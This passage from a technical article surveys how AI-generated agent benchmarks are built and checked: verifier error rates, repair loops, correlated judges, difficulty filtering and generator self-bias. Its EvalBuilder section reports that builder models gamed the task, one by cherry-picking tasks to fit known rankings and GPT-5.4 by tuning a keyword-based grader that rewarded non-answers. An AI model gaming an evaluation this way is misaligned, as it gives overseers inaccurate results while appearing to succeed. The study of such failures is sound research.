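However, the assumption of equal chances rarely holds. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, the share that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

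The same thing would happen to tasks. Suppose that half the contexts are easy, with 80% of drafts valid, and half are hard, with 20% valid. On average, 50% of drafts are still valid, and first drafts still have a purity of 0.80. But most of the easy contexts pass in the first round and drop out, so purity falls to 0.72 for second drafts and 0.64 for third drafts, even though each draft is new.

### What repair changes

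A repaired draft depends on the one before it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four probabilities. Two are the verifier's error rates, f and r. The other two are α, the probability that a repair makes an invalid draft valid, and β, the probability that it makes a valid draft invalid.

In a hypothetical example, a generator starts 1,000 tasks, and half of the first drafts are valid. The verifier rejects 20% of valid drafts and accepts 20% of invalid ones. Repair fixes 20% of the invalid drafts it receives and damages 10% of the valid ones. The loop allows up to two repairs per task.

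| Round | Valid drafts checked | Invalid drafts checked | Valid drafts accepted | Invalid drafts accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 170 | 330 | 136 | 66 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 83 | 215 | 67 | 43 | 0.61 |
| All | | | 603 | 209 | 0.74 |

After the first round, the verifier sends back 100 valid drafts and 400 invalid ones. Repair keeps 90 of the valid drafts intact and fixes 80 of the invalid ones, so 170 of the 500 are now valid. The verifier is as accurate as before, but it is now checking a worse set of drafts, so a larger share of the drafts it passes are invalid. The loop ends with a yield of 0.81 and a purity of 0.74. With more rounds, the purity of newly passed drafts would level off at about 0.58.

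Three fresh drafts of equal difficulty would have produced 700 valid tasks at a purity of 0.80. Repair does worse here because only 34% of the rejected drafts are valid after repair, while 50% of new drafts are valid. To match new drafts in the second round, repair would have to fix 40% of the invalid drafts. This comparison leaves out the main reason to repair a task, which is that a new draft may be easier.

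Developers seldom measure β, but repairs do cause damage. *Seq@K* (2026) tests how models respond to a series of feedback messages. In its tests, many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. Similarly, a repair meant to fix an ambiguity in Dana's task leaked the answer.

How much late passes matter also depends on how common they are. Only 87 of the 6,000 tasks in AssetForge's library arm passed after a repair. Even if all 87 were invalid, they would lower purity by less than 1.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' counts don't separate the tasks that needed one repair from those that needed two. In FACET, more than half of the accepted tasks needed repair, so a drop in purity like the one in the table would affect most of the set.

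### When to stop at a pass

Wu and colleagues derive a rule for when another repair is worthwhile. Suppose a draft has probability b of being valid. A repair changes this probability to (1 − β)b + α(1 − b), so the expected gain is:

```
gain = α(1 − b) − βb
```

The first term is the chance of fixing an invalid draft, and the second is the chance of damaging a valid one. The gain is positive only when b is below α/(α + β).

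In the illustration, this threshold is 0.2/0.3, about 0.67. A first-round pass has an 80% chance of being valid, and another repair would reduce that to 76%, so stopping is better. Second-round passes are almost exactly at the threshold, so another repair would make almost no difference. A third-round pass has a 61% chance of being valid, which is below the threshold, but another repair would raise that only to 63%.

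A second check is much more useful for late passes. If another verifier had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first verifier's, it would keep 53 of the 67 valid third-round passes and only 9 of the 43 invalid ones, giving a purity of 0.86. Checking every second- and third-round pass this way would raise the purity of the whole set from 0.74 to 0.82, but would discard 41 of the 603 valid tasks.

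The condition for stopping at a pass can also be written in odds, with v now standing for the share of valid drafts among those that enter the round:

```
v/(1 − v) × (1 − r)/f  ≥  α/β
```

The second factor measures how strongly a pass indicates that a draft is valid. In the illustration, this factor is 4 and the right-hand side is 2, so a pass is good enough if at least a third of the drafts entering the round are valid. The valid share is 50% in the first round, 34% in the second and 28% in the third.

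This rule only compares keeping a draft with repairing it once more. If repairs never did any damage, the threshold would be 1 and the rule would always favour another repair. A benchmark builder can also discard a draft, and a draft above the threshold can still be too risky to keep. If an invalid task does c times as much harm as a valid task does good, a pass is worth keeping only when its purity is above c/(1 + c). With c = 2, this would exclude the third-round passes in the illustration, and with c = 4, it would exclude the second-round ones too. Stroebl and colleagues weighed harm against benefit in this way for their programs. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even when the compute used by the attempts was not counted.

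*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows that repeating one audit until tasks pass can leave many faults that a different audit finds. Its developers started from 731 programming tasks, and an automated audit flagged 387 of them. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two different audits of the whole set then flagged 200 tasks. After reviewing every flag, the engineers kept 43 of these tasks unchanged, repaired 68 and discarded 89. Because the 200 could include tasks that had passed the first audit without revision, these counts don't show whether the revised tasks were worse than the others.

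### VRR-Stop

Wu and colleagues turned their rule into a procedure called VRR-Stop. The verifier votes eight times on each draft. The procedure estimates f and r from repeated votes and estimates α and β from up to 300 labelled repairs. It then uses the votes to update the probability that the current draft is valid, and repairs the draft again only while that probability is below the threshold.

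The main test used 500 school-level maths problems and a model with 3 billion parameters, which wrote, checked and repaired the answers:

| Policy | Correct final answers | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when a majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Five forced repairs | 11.6% | 5 |

VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points, mostly because the repairs were so harmful. For this stress test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the repairer's copy of the problem while the verifier kept the original. In one case, a correct answer of $75 received only four of the verifier's eight votes. The repairer, whose copy had "17 minutes" instead of 10, then changed the answer to $40, and the verifier gave this wrong answer six votes.

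Task pipelines don't force repairs on drafts that have passed, so the second row is closer to how they work. VRR-Stop scored 3.2 points higher than that row. It also scored 2.2 points higher than making no repairs, but the 95% confidence interval was −0.4 to 4.8, so it may be no better than leaving drafts alone. The models in the study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those that write benchmark tasks.

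Without the corrupted copies, five forced repairs raised the same small model's success from 74.0% to 87.5%, and VRR-Stop reached 84.5%. Repairs fixed 42% of wrong answers and damaged 2% of right ones, so repairing an answer helped on average if its chance of being right was below a threshold of 95%. Given the measured error rates, an answer that passed a single vote had about an 84% chance of being right, so stopping there would have been too early. In the stress setting, the threshold was 29%, and an answer that failed a single vote still had a 39% chance of being right, so repairing it would have done more harm than good on average.

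The procedure also depends on good estimates of the verifier's errors. Llama-3-8B accepted right answers barely more often than wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimated its false rejection rate at 8% when it was 61%, and success fell from 80.3% without repair to 22.3%. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the earlier draft unless the new one receives at least five more of the eight votes. This rule brought success back to 79.3%. A task pipeline could follow it if it saved every version of a draft.

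### Why more votes don't remove a shared blind spot

Asking a verifier several times helps only with errors that vary from one call to the next. A false acceptance rate of 20% could mean that every invalid task has a 20% chance of passing any one call. A majority vote over nine independent calls would then pass only 2% of invalid tasks. But the same rate could also mean that one invalid task in five passes every time, in which case the majority vote would still pass 20%. For example, a verifier that doesn't check whether a request reveals the answer will pass Dana's request for flight B on every call.

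According to Iyengar, a majority vote raises purity if and only if it increases the acceptance of valid work by a larger factor than the acceptance of invalid work. He tested this on answers that eight model judges had assessed, with each call going to a randomly chosen judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, going from one call to nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and purity rose. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the same change raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers grew by a larger factor, so purity fell. This happened because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

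Using two different verifiers has the same limit if they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their false acceptance rates are f₁ and f₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

```
both accept = f₁f₂ + ρ·√(f₁(1 − f₁))·√(f₂(1 − f₂))
```

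The next table applies this to the earlier example, where half the drafts are valid and every error rate is 0.2. A draft must now pass both verifiers, and their false rejections are as correlated as their false acceptances.

| Correlation of errors | Invalid drafts that pass both | Valid drafts that pass both | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 64.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 68.8% | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 73.6% | 0.84 |
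| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.80 |

Measured correlations are well above zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)
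```

For nine judges, the result is 2.18, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Blueprint committees like APIGen-MT's probably have the same weakness, although Kohli didn't test judges on tasks.

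Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation but may not remove many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the correlation. A more accurate verifier may therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built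 for making decisions and found correlated errors there too.

The generator and the verifier can also share mistaken assumptions, as the models' own tests and the faulty graders did in *VerifierBench*, so that the verifier misses the resulting faults. Feedback can make this worse because it removes the faults that the verifier detects, and those left in repaired drafts are more often ones it misses. The false acceptance rate would then rise from round to round, and fewer of the drafts accepted in late rounds would be sound than the illustration suggests.

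The verifier's error rate can also change when developers switch to a better generator. On a set of programming problems with basic tests, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, but they were more plausible. An error rate measured with an older generator may therefore be too low for a newer one.

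Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A task pipeline could do the same by making a second version of Dana's task in which the reference solution and the grader require flight D, which is on the wrong day. A verifier that accepts both versions has made a mistake. The method misses consistent errors, such as accepting the wrong version and rejecting the right one. On three of the datasets, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in verdicts that models gave in text, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

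### How reliable verifiers are in practice

TASTE is one of the few pipelines that report both of their verifier's error rates. Keren and colleagues tested its solver, which attempts each task with part of the answer as a hint, on existing τ²-bench tasks. They labeled a task valid if the published corrections left it unchanged, and invalid if the corrections changed an action or rewrote much of the instruction. They excluded tasks with minor corrections.

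Precision, the share of passing tasks that were valid, was 1.0 for the airline and 0.97 for the shop. Recall, the share of valid tasks that passed, was 0.75 for the airline and 0.83 for the shop. Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is "almost certainly valid".

But most of the tasks in this test were valid to begin with. Only 8 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 86 shop tasks were invalid. Keren and colleagues don't give the underlying counts, but the rounded figures for the shop imply that about 64 of the 77 valid tasks passed, along with 2 of the 9 invalid ones. That is a false acceptance rate of about 22%. If half of the drafts reaching the solver were invalid, the purity would be:

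```
0.83 / (0.83 + 2/9) ≈ 0.79
```

Two out of nine is also a very uncertain estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 3% to 60%, which would put the purity between 0.58 and 0.97. None of the 8 invalid airline tasks passed, but even that is compatible with a rate of up to 37%. The share of invalid drafts that reach the solver is unknown, though the earlier code checks and policy review probably keep it below half. On the other hand, people wrote the faulty tasks in this test, and Gemini-3-Flash may be worse at noticing faults in tasks it wrote itself.

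*D3-Gym* (2026), which builds tasks from scientific data analysis, has a somewhat stronger test of false acceptance. One of its authors labelled 52 task outputs. GPT-5.2 agreed on 48, and its four errors were all false rejections. The reported precision and recall imply that 21 of the outputs were bad and that GPT-5.2 caught all of them. The table compares these results with the human audit of VeriGen by Lv and colleagues, which concerned graders instead of task verifiers. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

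| Check | Invalid items passed | Valid items failed | Purity if half the items were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE's solver, airline | 0 of 8 | 25% | 1.00 |
| TASTE's solver, shop | about 2 of 9 | 17% | 0.79 |
| D3-Gym's judge | 0 of 21 | 4 of 31 | 1.00 |
| VeriGen's graders | 11 of 43 | 17 of 117 | 0.77 |

Other audits report a single figure. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Rana and Ivanov's Anchor, generates training examples for agents that operate a desktop. An agent starts from the middle of a human-checked demonstration and pursues a new goal. A model then writes a description of the completed task, and a verifier judges whether the final screen satisfies it. People agreed with the verifier on 87 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%).

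Wei, Zhao and colleagues call the 87% figure the verifier's accuracy, but they drew the sample "after verification". If it contained only runs that the verifier had accepted, 87% is the purity, and the audit can't show how many good runs the verifier rejected. They describe most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases. The same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote the descriptions and checked the runs against them, so it could have misread a screen the same way both times.

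*X-Coder* (2026), which generates programming tasks for training, reports a similar figure. Its pipeline chooses expected outputs by a vote among several solutions, then uses those outputs to select a reference solution. When people checked 150 of the resulting tasks, 87.3% had a correct reference solution, and the same share had correct expected outputs. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% were empty because the tasks asked for a function but didn't specify how the program should read its input or print its result. More votes would probably have confirmed the empty outputs. The team added a simple rule that rejects them.

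Most verifiers haven't been tested on enough invalid tasks to show that they rarely accept one. If a verifier rejects all 20 invalid tasks in a test, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 14%, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, developers would need to test the verifier on about 60 invalid tasks, and it would have to reject every one.

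## What filtering does to difficulty, variety and model rankings

Even if a verifier rejected every invalid task, the benchmark could still measure agents poorly. It might contain too few hard tasks to separate strong agents from weak ones, or it might favour the model that wrote the tasks.

### How a trial solver removes hard tasks

If a filter keeps only the tasks that a trial solver can complete, most of the valid tasks it rejects are hard ones. Suppose a generator writes 300 valid tasks, 100 at each of three difficulty levels, and the solver gets two attempts at each task. The last two columns show how two agents would score at each level.

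| Difficulty | Solver's success per attempt | Tasks kept | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99 of 100 | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 50% | 75 of 100 | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 10% | 19 of 100 | 10% | 50% |
| All 300 tasks | | | 55% | 75% |
| The 193 tasks kept | | | 73% | 85% |

The filter rejects 107 valid tasks, of which 81 are hard. Hard tasks fall from a third of the drafts to a tenth of the benchmark, and the gap between the two agents shrinks from 20 points to 12.

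More attempts would reduce the loss, and ten would keep 65 of the 100 hard tasks. Hints also help, which is one reason TASTE gives its solver partial answers. Even with hints, that solver failed a quarter of the valid airline tasks in τ²-bench. TASTE's own airline tasks are about four times as long, so TASTE probably rejects a larger share of the valid ones.

### How TASTE makes tasks harder after validation

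Keren and colleagues deal with this by validating a plain version of each task first and making it harder afterwards. In the plain version, the customer cooperates and states every step. Gemini-3-Pro then rewrites the task in three calls:

1. It examines each reference call that changes a record and picks a way to mislead the agent from a prepared catalogue. The customer might describe a record vaguely when a similar one exists, demand something the policy forbids, or withhold information.
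2. It adds decoy records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.
3. It rewrites the customer's instructions to use the decoys and the chosen tricks.

The reference calls stay the same. In one airline task, the customer originally gives his booking numbers and names the flights he wants. After the rewrite, he tells the agent to find his bookings itself, and two of them are to the New York area. He also wants to pay with a card that isn't in his profile and claims a higher membership level than he has. In Dana's task, the pipeline could add a standard-fare flight at $140 on 12 May with no free seats, and Dana could insist that her status exempts her from the fare rule, but the correct result would still be flight B.

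The hinted solver then attempts the rewritten task. If it keeps failing, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite without decoys, and if the solver fails on that too, the pipeline keeps the plain version. The filter still lowers the benchmark's difficulty, because the hardest rewrites are the most likely to be replaced, but the benchmark keeps easier versions of those tasks instead of losing them.

Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated user. They report that Gemini-3-Flash's scores fall from 0.82–0.94 on the corrected τ²-bench tasks to 0.28–0.61 on their new tasks. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks it solved in all three attempts, a stricter measure than the others. Its average success rates on the new tasks range from 0.34 to 0.61. The table gives these averages for the agents tested with Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated customer, except Gemini-2.5-Flash.

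| Agent, corrected τ²-bench → TASTE | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Nearly every score fell. The exceptions were DeepSeek-3.1 on the retail tasks and Qwen-32B on the telecom tasks with GPT-5.2 as the customer, where Qwen-32B's score rose from 0.28 to 0.31. The model rankings also changed. Gemini-3-Flash had tied for first on the original airline tasks but came fourth on the new ones.

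### What a lower score shows

Defects lower scores just as difficulty does, so a fall in scores alone doesn't show that a test is better. Keren and colleagues, for example, chose Gemini over GPT-5.2 to rewrite tasks because it lowered scores more. In a comparison with two agents, success rates were 36% to 55% lower than on the plain tasks when Gemini did the rewriting, and 16% to 37% lower when GPT-5.2 did. A model that introduced more defects would also have been chosen on this basis.

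The results almost entirely rule out tasks that are impossible to complete. Agents solved 263 of the 278 tasks at least once without hints. The other 15 (one airline, seven retail and seven telecom) are the ones Keren and colleagues read and judged valid.

That audit provides little evidence about ambiguous tasks. An agent that guesses between two tied flights can pass by luck, and with 11 pairings at least one almost certainly would, so the task would not be among the 15 that anyone read. One retail rewrite comes close to being ambiguous. The customer first asks to cancel an order because it is "too expensive". She says she ordered it by mistake, which is the reason in the reference solution, only if the agent refuses the first reason or a discount. An agent that cancels the order straight away would probably record a different reason and fail. Whether it should fail depends on how clearly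 the shop's policy excludes the first reason.

The harder instructions also demand more of the simulated user, which has to mislead the agent, react to several possible replies and still end up making the right request. On the original airline tasks, Gemini-3-Flash beat GPT-5.2 whichever of the two models played the user. On the new ones, it lost 0.34 to 0.49 when Gemini-3-Flash played the user and won 0.56 to 0.34 when GPT-5.2 did. Some of this is noise, because there are only 50 tasks, and the other two domains show no such reversal. But if a ranking depends on which model plays the user, it reflects that model's behavior as well as the agents' ability.

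Part of the difficulty comes from task length. When Keren and colleagues split the tasks by the length of the reference solution, success was 13 to 20 percentage points lower on those with longer solutions. When they split the airline and retail tasks by the share of calls that change a record, the gap was 16 to 31 points. Final-state grading makes such a gap likely, because every change has to be right. An agent that gets each change right 80% of the time would pass 80% of tasks with one change but 51% of tasks with three.

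Keren and colleagues also adapted their method to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate applications. AppWorld has no simulated user. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 plain tasks, and the pipeline then made them harder. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a single run.

| Agent | 24 official tasks | 50 plain tasks | 50 hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
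| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

DeepSeek-3.1 scored far below the other agents on the official tasks, but all four scored about the same on the plain tasks. Hardening lowered the scores by 24 to 34 points without restoring the gap. The samples are small enough that a ten-point difference between two agents on 50 tasks could be due to chance. The pipeline also hardened the tasks against two of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash, which may have lowered their scores relative to the other two. Even so, making tasks harder for all agents evidently doesn't guarantee that the tasks distinguish between them.

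### Fifteen rounds of rewriting

In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li and colleagues make command-line training tasks harder over repeated rounds. Each round lengthens a task's reference solution, then updates the grader and the instruction to match. Tasks that pass validation are used as seeds for the next round. From 639 seed tasks, 15 rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each.

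One lineage starts with a request to run a comparison tool on two pairs of files. By the last round, the agent has to repair the configuration and the data, regenerate every comparison, write reports and pass the project's tests. The reference solution grows from 10 lines to 347. Across all tasks, the median solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the last, while the median instruction grew only from 85 words to 122. The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%.

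Every accepted task still has a reference solution that passes the grader, so the pipeline can make tasks well beyond the solver's ability without discarding them. Requiring a trial solver to succeed would have eliminated nearly all the tasks in the last round. But unless a benchmark gives partial credit, it separates agents no better when an agent solves 2.5% of the tasks than when it solves 97.5%. Li and colleagues record the share of checks passed, which averaged 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the last round. When records of agents' attempts are available, their rule for choosing seeds favours tasks of intermediate difficulty. It marks down tasks that agents nearly always solve because they are too easy, and tasks that agents almost never solve because they may be unstable. The penalty for rarely solved tasks creates a bias against hard tasks, though a weaker one than requiring a trial solver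 to succeed.

Repeated selection also narrows the set, even though the pipeline limits how many tasks may come from one parent, category or type of rewrite. Of the 363 seeds with descendants in the first round, 218 still had some in the last. The median similarity between a task and its closest neighbour rose from 0.22 to 0.46. A standard measure of how evenly the tasks are spread over 19 subject areas barely changed, from 0.821 to 0.817, but it is insensitive to small categories. Machine learning made up 0.3% of the seeds and disappeared by the fifth round, and the share of networking tasks fell from 3.1% to 0.9%. To keep a rare kind of task, a benchmark builder would need to reserve places for it.

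To check the quality of the later tasks, Li and colleagues used two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to review samples of accepted tasks and a third copy to settle disagreements. The reviewers scored each task from 1 to 5 on its value as terminal work and on seven aspects of quality, such as the fairness of the grader. "Release readiness" is the average of those seven scores.

| Source | Tasks compared | Task value | Release readiness |
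|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, instruction written first | best 40 | 4.24 | 4.59 |
| One rewrite, solution written first | best 40 | 4.30 | 4.63 |
| Round 1 | best 40 | 4.33 | 4.80 |
| Round 5 | best 20 | 4.70 | 4.71 |
| Round 10 | best 17 | 4.79 | 4.65 |
| Round 15 | best 10 | 4.85 | 4.63 |

Judged value rises with each round, while readiness falls. The comparison covers only the best tasks from each source, ranked by the average of the same two scores that the table reports, so it doesn't show what a typical task from the last round is like. Li and colleagues took fewer tasks from later rounds because fewer qualified. A stricter cut raises the average even if the underlying tasks are no better, which could explain some of the rise in value but can't easily explain the fall in readiness. The largest drop between the first and last rounds was in how reasonable the reference solutions were,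 from 4.81 to 4.50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the tasks, so the reviewers may share its idea of what makes a task valuable.

### Tasks that favour the model that wrote them

People tend to do better on tests they wrote themselves, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, found the same in language models. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they compare each model's accuracy with the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

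```
relative score = accuracy of the model / average accuracy of the reference models
self-bias      = relative score on the model's own benchmark
                 − relative score on a human-written benchmark
```

If a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it matches the average on the human-written benchmark, its relative score there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

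Seven models wrote benchmarks in mathematics and in language understanding, and all seven were tested on them. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language. To find the causes of this bias, Yuan and colleagues replaced one part of a human-written benchmark at a time. Where the experiment needed new human wording or answers, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators.

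| Possible cause | What the model under test supplied | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | The answer key, for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | A rewording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total. The answer key accounts for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language. When a model writes a wrong answer into the key and later gives the same answer on the test, it gets credit, while models that answer correctly lose a point.

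A reference solution can cause the same bias in an agent benchmark. If the generator overlooked the fare rule, the reference solution would move Dana to flight C. An agent built on the same model would be more likely to make the same mistake and pass, while an agent that followed the rule would fail. Programs that test the solution against the policy, like those in APIGen-MT, would catch this mistake, but not a misreading that the generator had also written into the tests.

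Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce self-bias. The generators share their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and correct their own answer keys after seeing how the other models answered. The final benchmark pools questions from all the generators, taking more from those whose benchmarks rank models most like the whole pool does. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered the self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the questions in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and weighting the shares lowered it to 0.014. Pooling also accounted for most of the reduction in the other two subjects. Averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure cut the self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

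The answer keys improved only slightly, from 87.7% to 89.2% correct in mathematics. Pooling questions from several generators mostly mixes each generator's mistakes with those of the others, so it makes the ranking fairer but only slightly raises the share of valid questions.

Yuan and colleagues tested only questions with a fixed answer, not agents that use tools and leave a final state for a program to check. The bias could be smaller for agent tasks, because executing the reference solution removes some wrong answer keys before any model is tested. The scores from TASTE allow a rough check, since Gemini-3-Flash wrote the plain versions of TASTE's tasks. With all the tested agents as the reference group and the corrected τ²-bench as the human-written benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash's self-bias is between −0.21 and −0.36 in five of the six combinations of domain and simulated user, and +0.21 in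 the sixth. Writing the tasks therefore gave it no visible advantage overall, though its unusually high scores on the original tasks may hide a small one. Yuan and colleagues also saw negative values, and traced them to models that had met the human-written benchmark in training.

### EvalBuilder: can models build a benchmark that ranks other models?

The most direct test of a generated benchmark is whether it ranks models in the right order. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to build a small, quick substitute for an expensive agent benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a grader. It could see seven models' scores on the expensive benchmark, read records of their runs, and test its own tasks on those models. Three more models were hidden from it until it finished. The researchers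 then collected new answers from all ten models and scored them with the builder's grader.

The main measure is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark ranks in the same order as the expensive one, counting only pairs that the expensive benchmark ranks in a definite order. Guessing would be right about half the time, and a tie on the new benchmark counts as wrong. The table separates pairs in which the builder had seen both models from pairs with at least one hidden model.

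| Builder | Terminal-Bench, both seen | Terminal-Bench, one or both hidden | SWE-bench, both seen | SWE-bench, one or both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| Average | 55% | 53% | 57% | 48% |

Over all pairs, the ten benchmarks agreed with the expensive ones between 41% and 69% of the time. The averages are close to what guessing would give. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the hidden models, but it was one of them, so a bias towards its own tasks could have helped if the expensive benchmark also ranks it highly. Six of the ten benchmarks shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size.

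Selecting tasks can produce a good ranking that doesn't last, as the construction records show. DeepSeek-V4-Flash first wrote 60 tasks for SWE-bench, many of which every model solved. It then picked nine on which the models' scores happened to match the known order. Nine were too few to submit, so it added 31 on which all seven visible models had scored the same. The resulting set ordered 90% of the pairs of visible models correctly, almost entirely because of the first nine tasks. When the researchers collected new answers to its final set of 50 tasks, agreement on the same pairs dropped to 55%.

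GPT-5.4 adjusted its grader instead of its tasks. The grader awarded points for keywords, signs of code and answer length, and GPT-5.4 tuned the penalties until the scores matched the known ones. The researchers then submitted non-answers made of the right keywords, an empty function and padding, which still scored highly. Testing the grader on a valid variant or a deliberately wrong solution would have shown that it was faulty, even without a known ranking for comparison.

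Zhu and colleagues ranked only ten models and reported one selected run per builder and benchmark, so the differences between builders may be chance. The substitutes were also single prompts with one graded answer each, while the originals require long sessions with tools. The weak agreement may therefore mean that short questions can't replace agent tasks, rather than that models can't write good agent tasks. Scores on the full conversational tasks in Levi and Kadar's IntellAgent tracked τ-bench scores much more closely, although for only six models. None of the research teams has both generated full agent tasks with a pipeline and checked the ranking on models that played no part in building them.

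## What audits find in finished benchmarks

A pipeline's own checks can't show how many faulty tasks they missed. Finding out requires a second inspection using a different method. Several teams have done this for both hand-built and generated benchmarks.

### What people reject after automatic checks

*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGenBench, which tests whether a model can turn a code repository or a long document into a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and scripts that another agent can follow. Models wrote the benchmark's tasks and test cases, and two automatic filters screened them. The first filter has a strong model attempt each task without a skill. If the model passes at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% with it, the task is too easy and goes back for revision. For the second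 filter, the pipeline writes a reference skill, refines it using the test results, and sends the task back if the task still fails with that skill.

People then inspected 678 candidates and kept 187, or 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues describe this review as a step for tasks that have passed the automatic checks, which implies that all 678 had passed, although they do not say so outright. A candidate had to meet five criteria:

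- moderate difficulty: it needs real use of the source material but is solvable from it;
- clear specification: it states the inputs, outputs, constraints and boundary conditions;
- quantitative evaluability: tests or defined measures can judge the result, without subjective opinion;
- sufficient coverage: the test cases include normal, edge and adversarial conditions;
- test-case quality: the references, tests and visible materials agree and do not leak answers.

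The 491 rejected candidates were not all invalid, because a task could fail for being too easy. Reviewers also sent repairable candidates back to the loop, and the paper doesn't break down the rejections by criterion. The share of valid tasks among the 678 candidates could therefore be well above 27.6%.

The automatic filters may also have increased the share of tasks with the faults that reviewers found. If a test case has a wrong expected output, the strong model will usually fail the task, so the task passes the difficulty filter. The pipeline refines the reference skill against the same test cases, so it may refine the skill to produce the wrong output, and the task then passes the second filter too. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but any pipeline that selects tasks that models fail and also fits its reference solution to the grader has this risk.

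### Hand-built benchmarks have faults too

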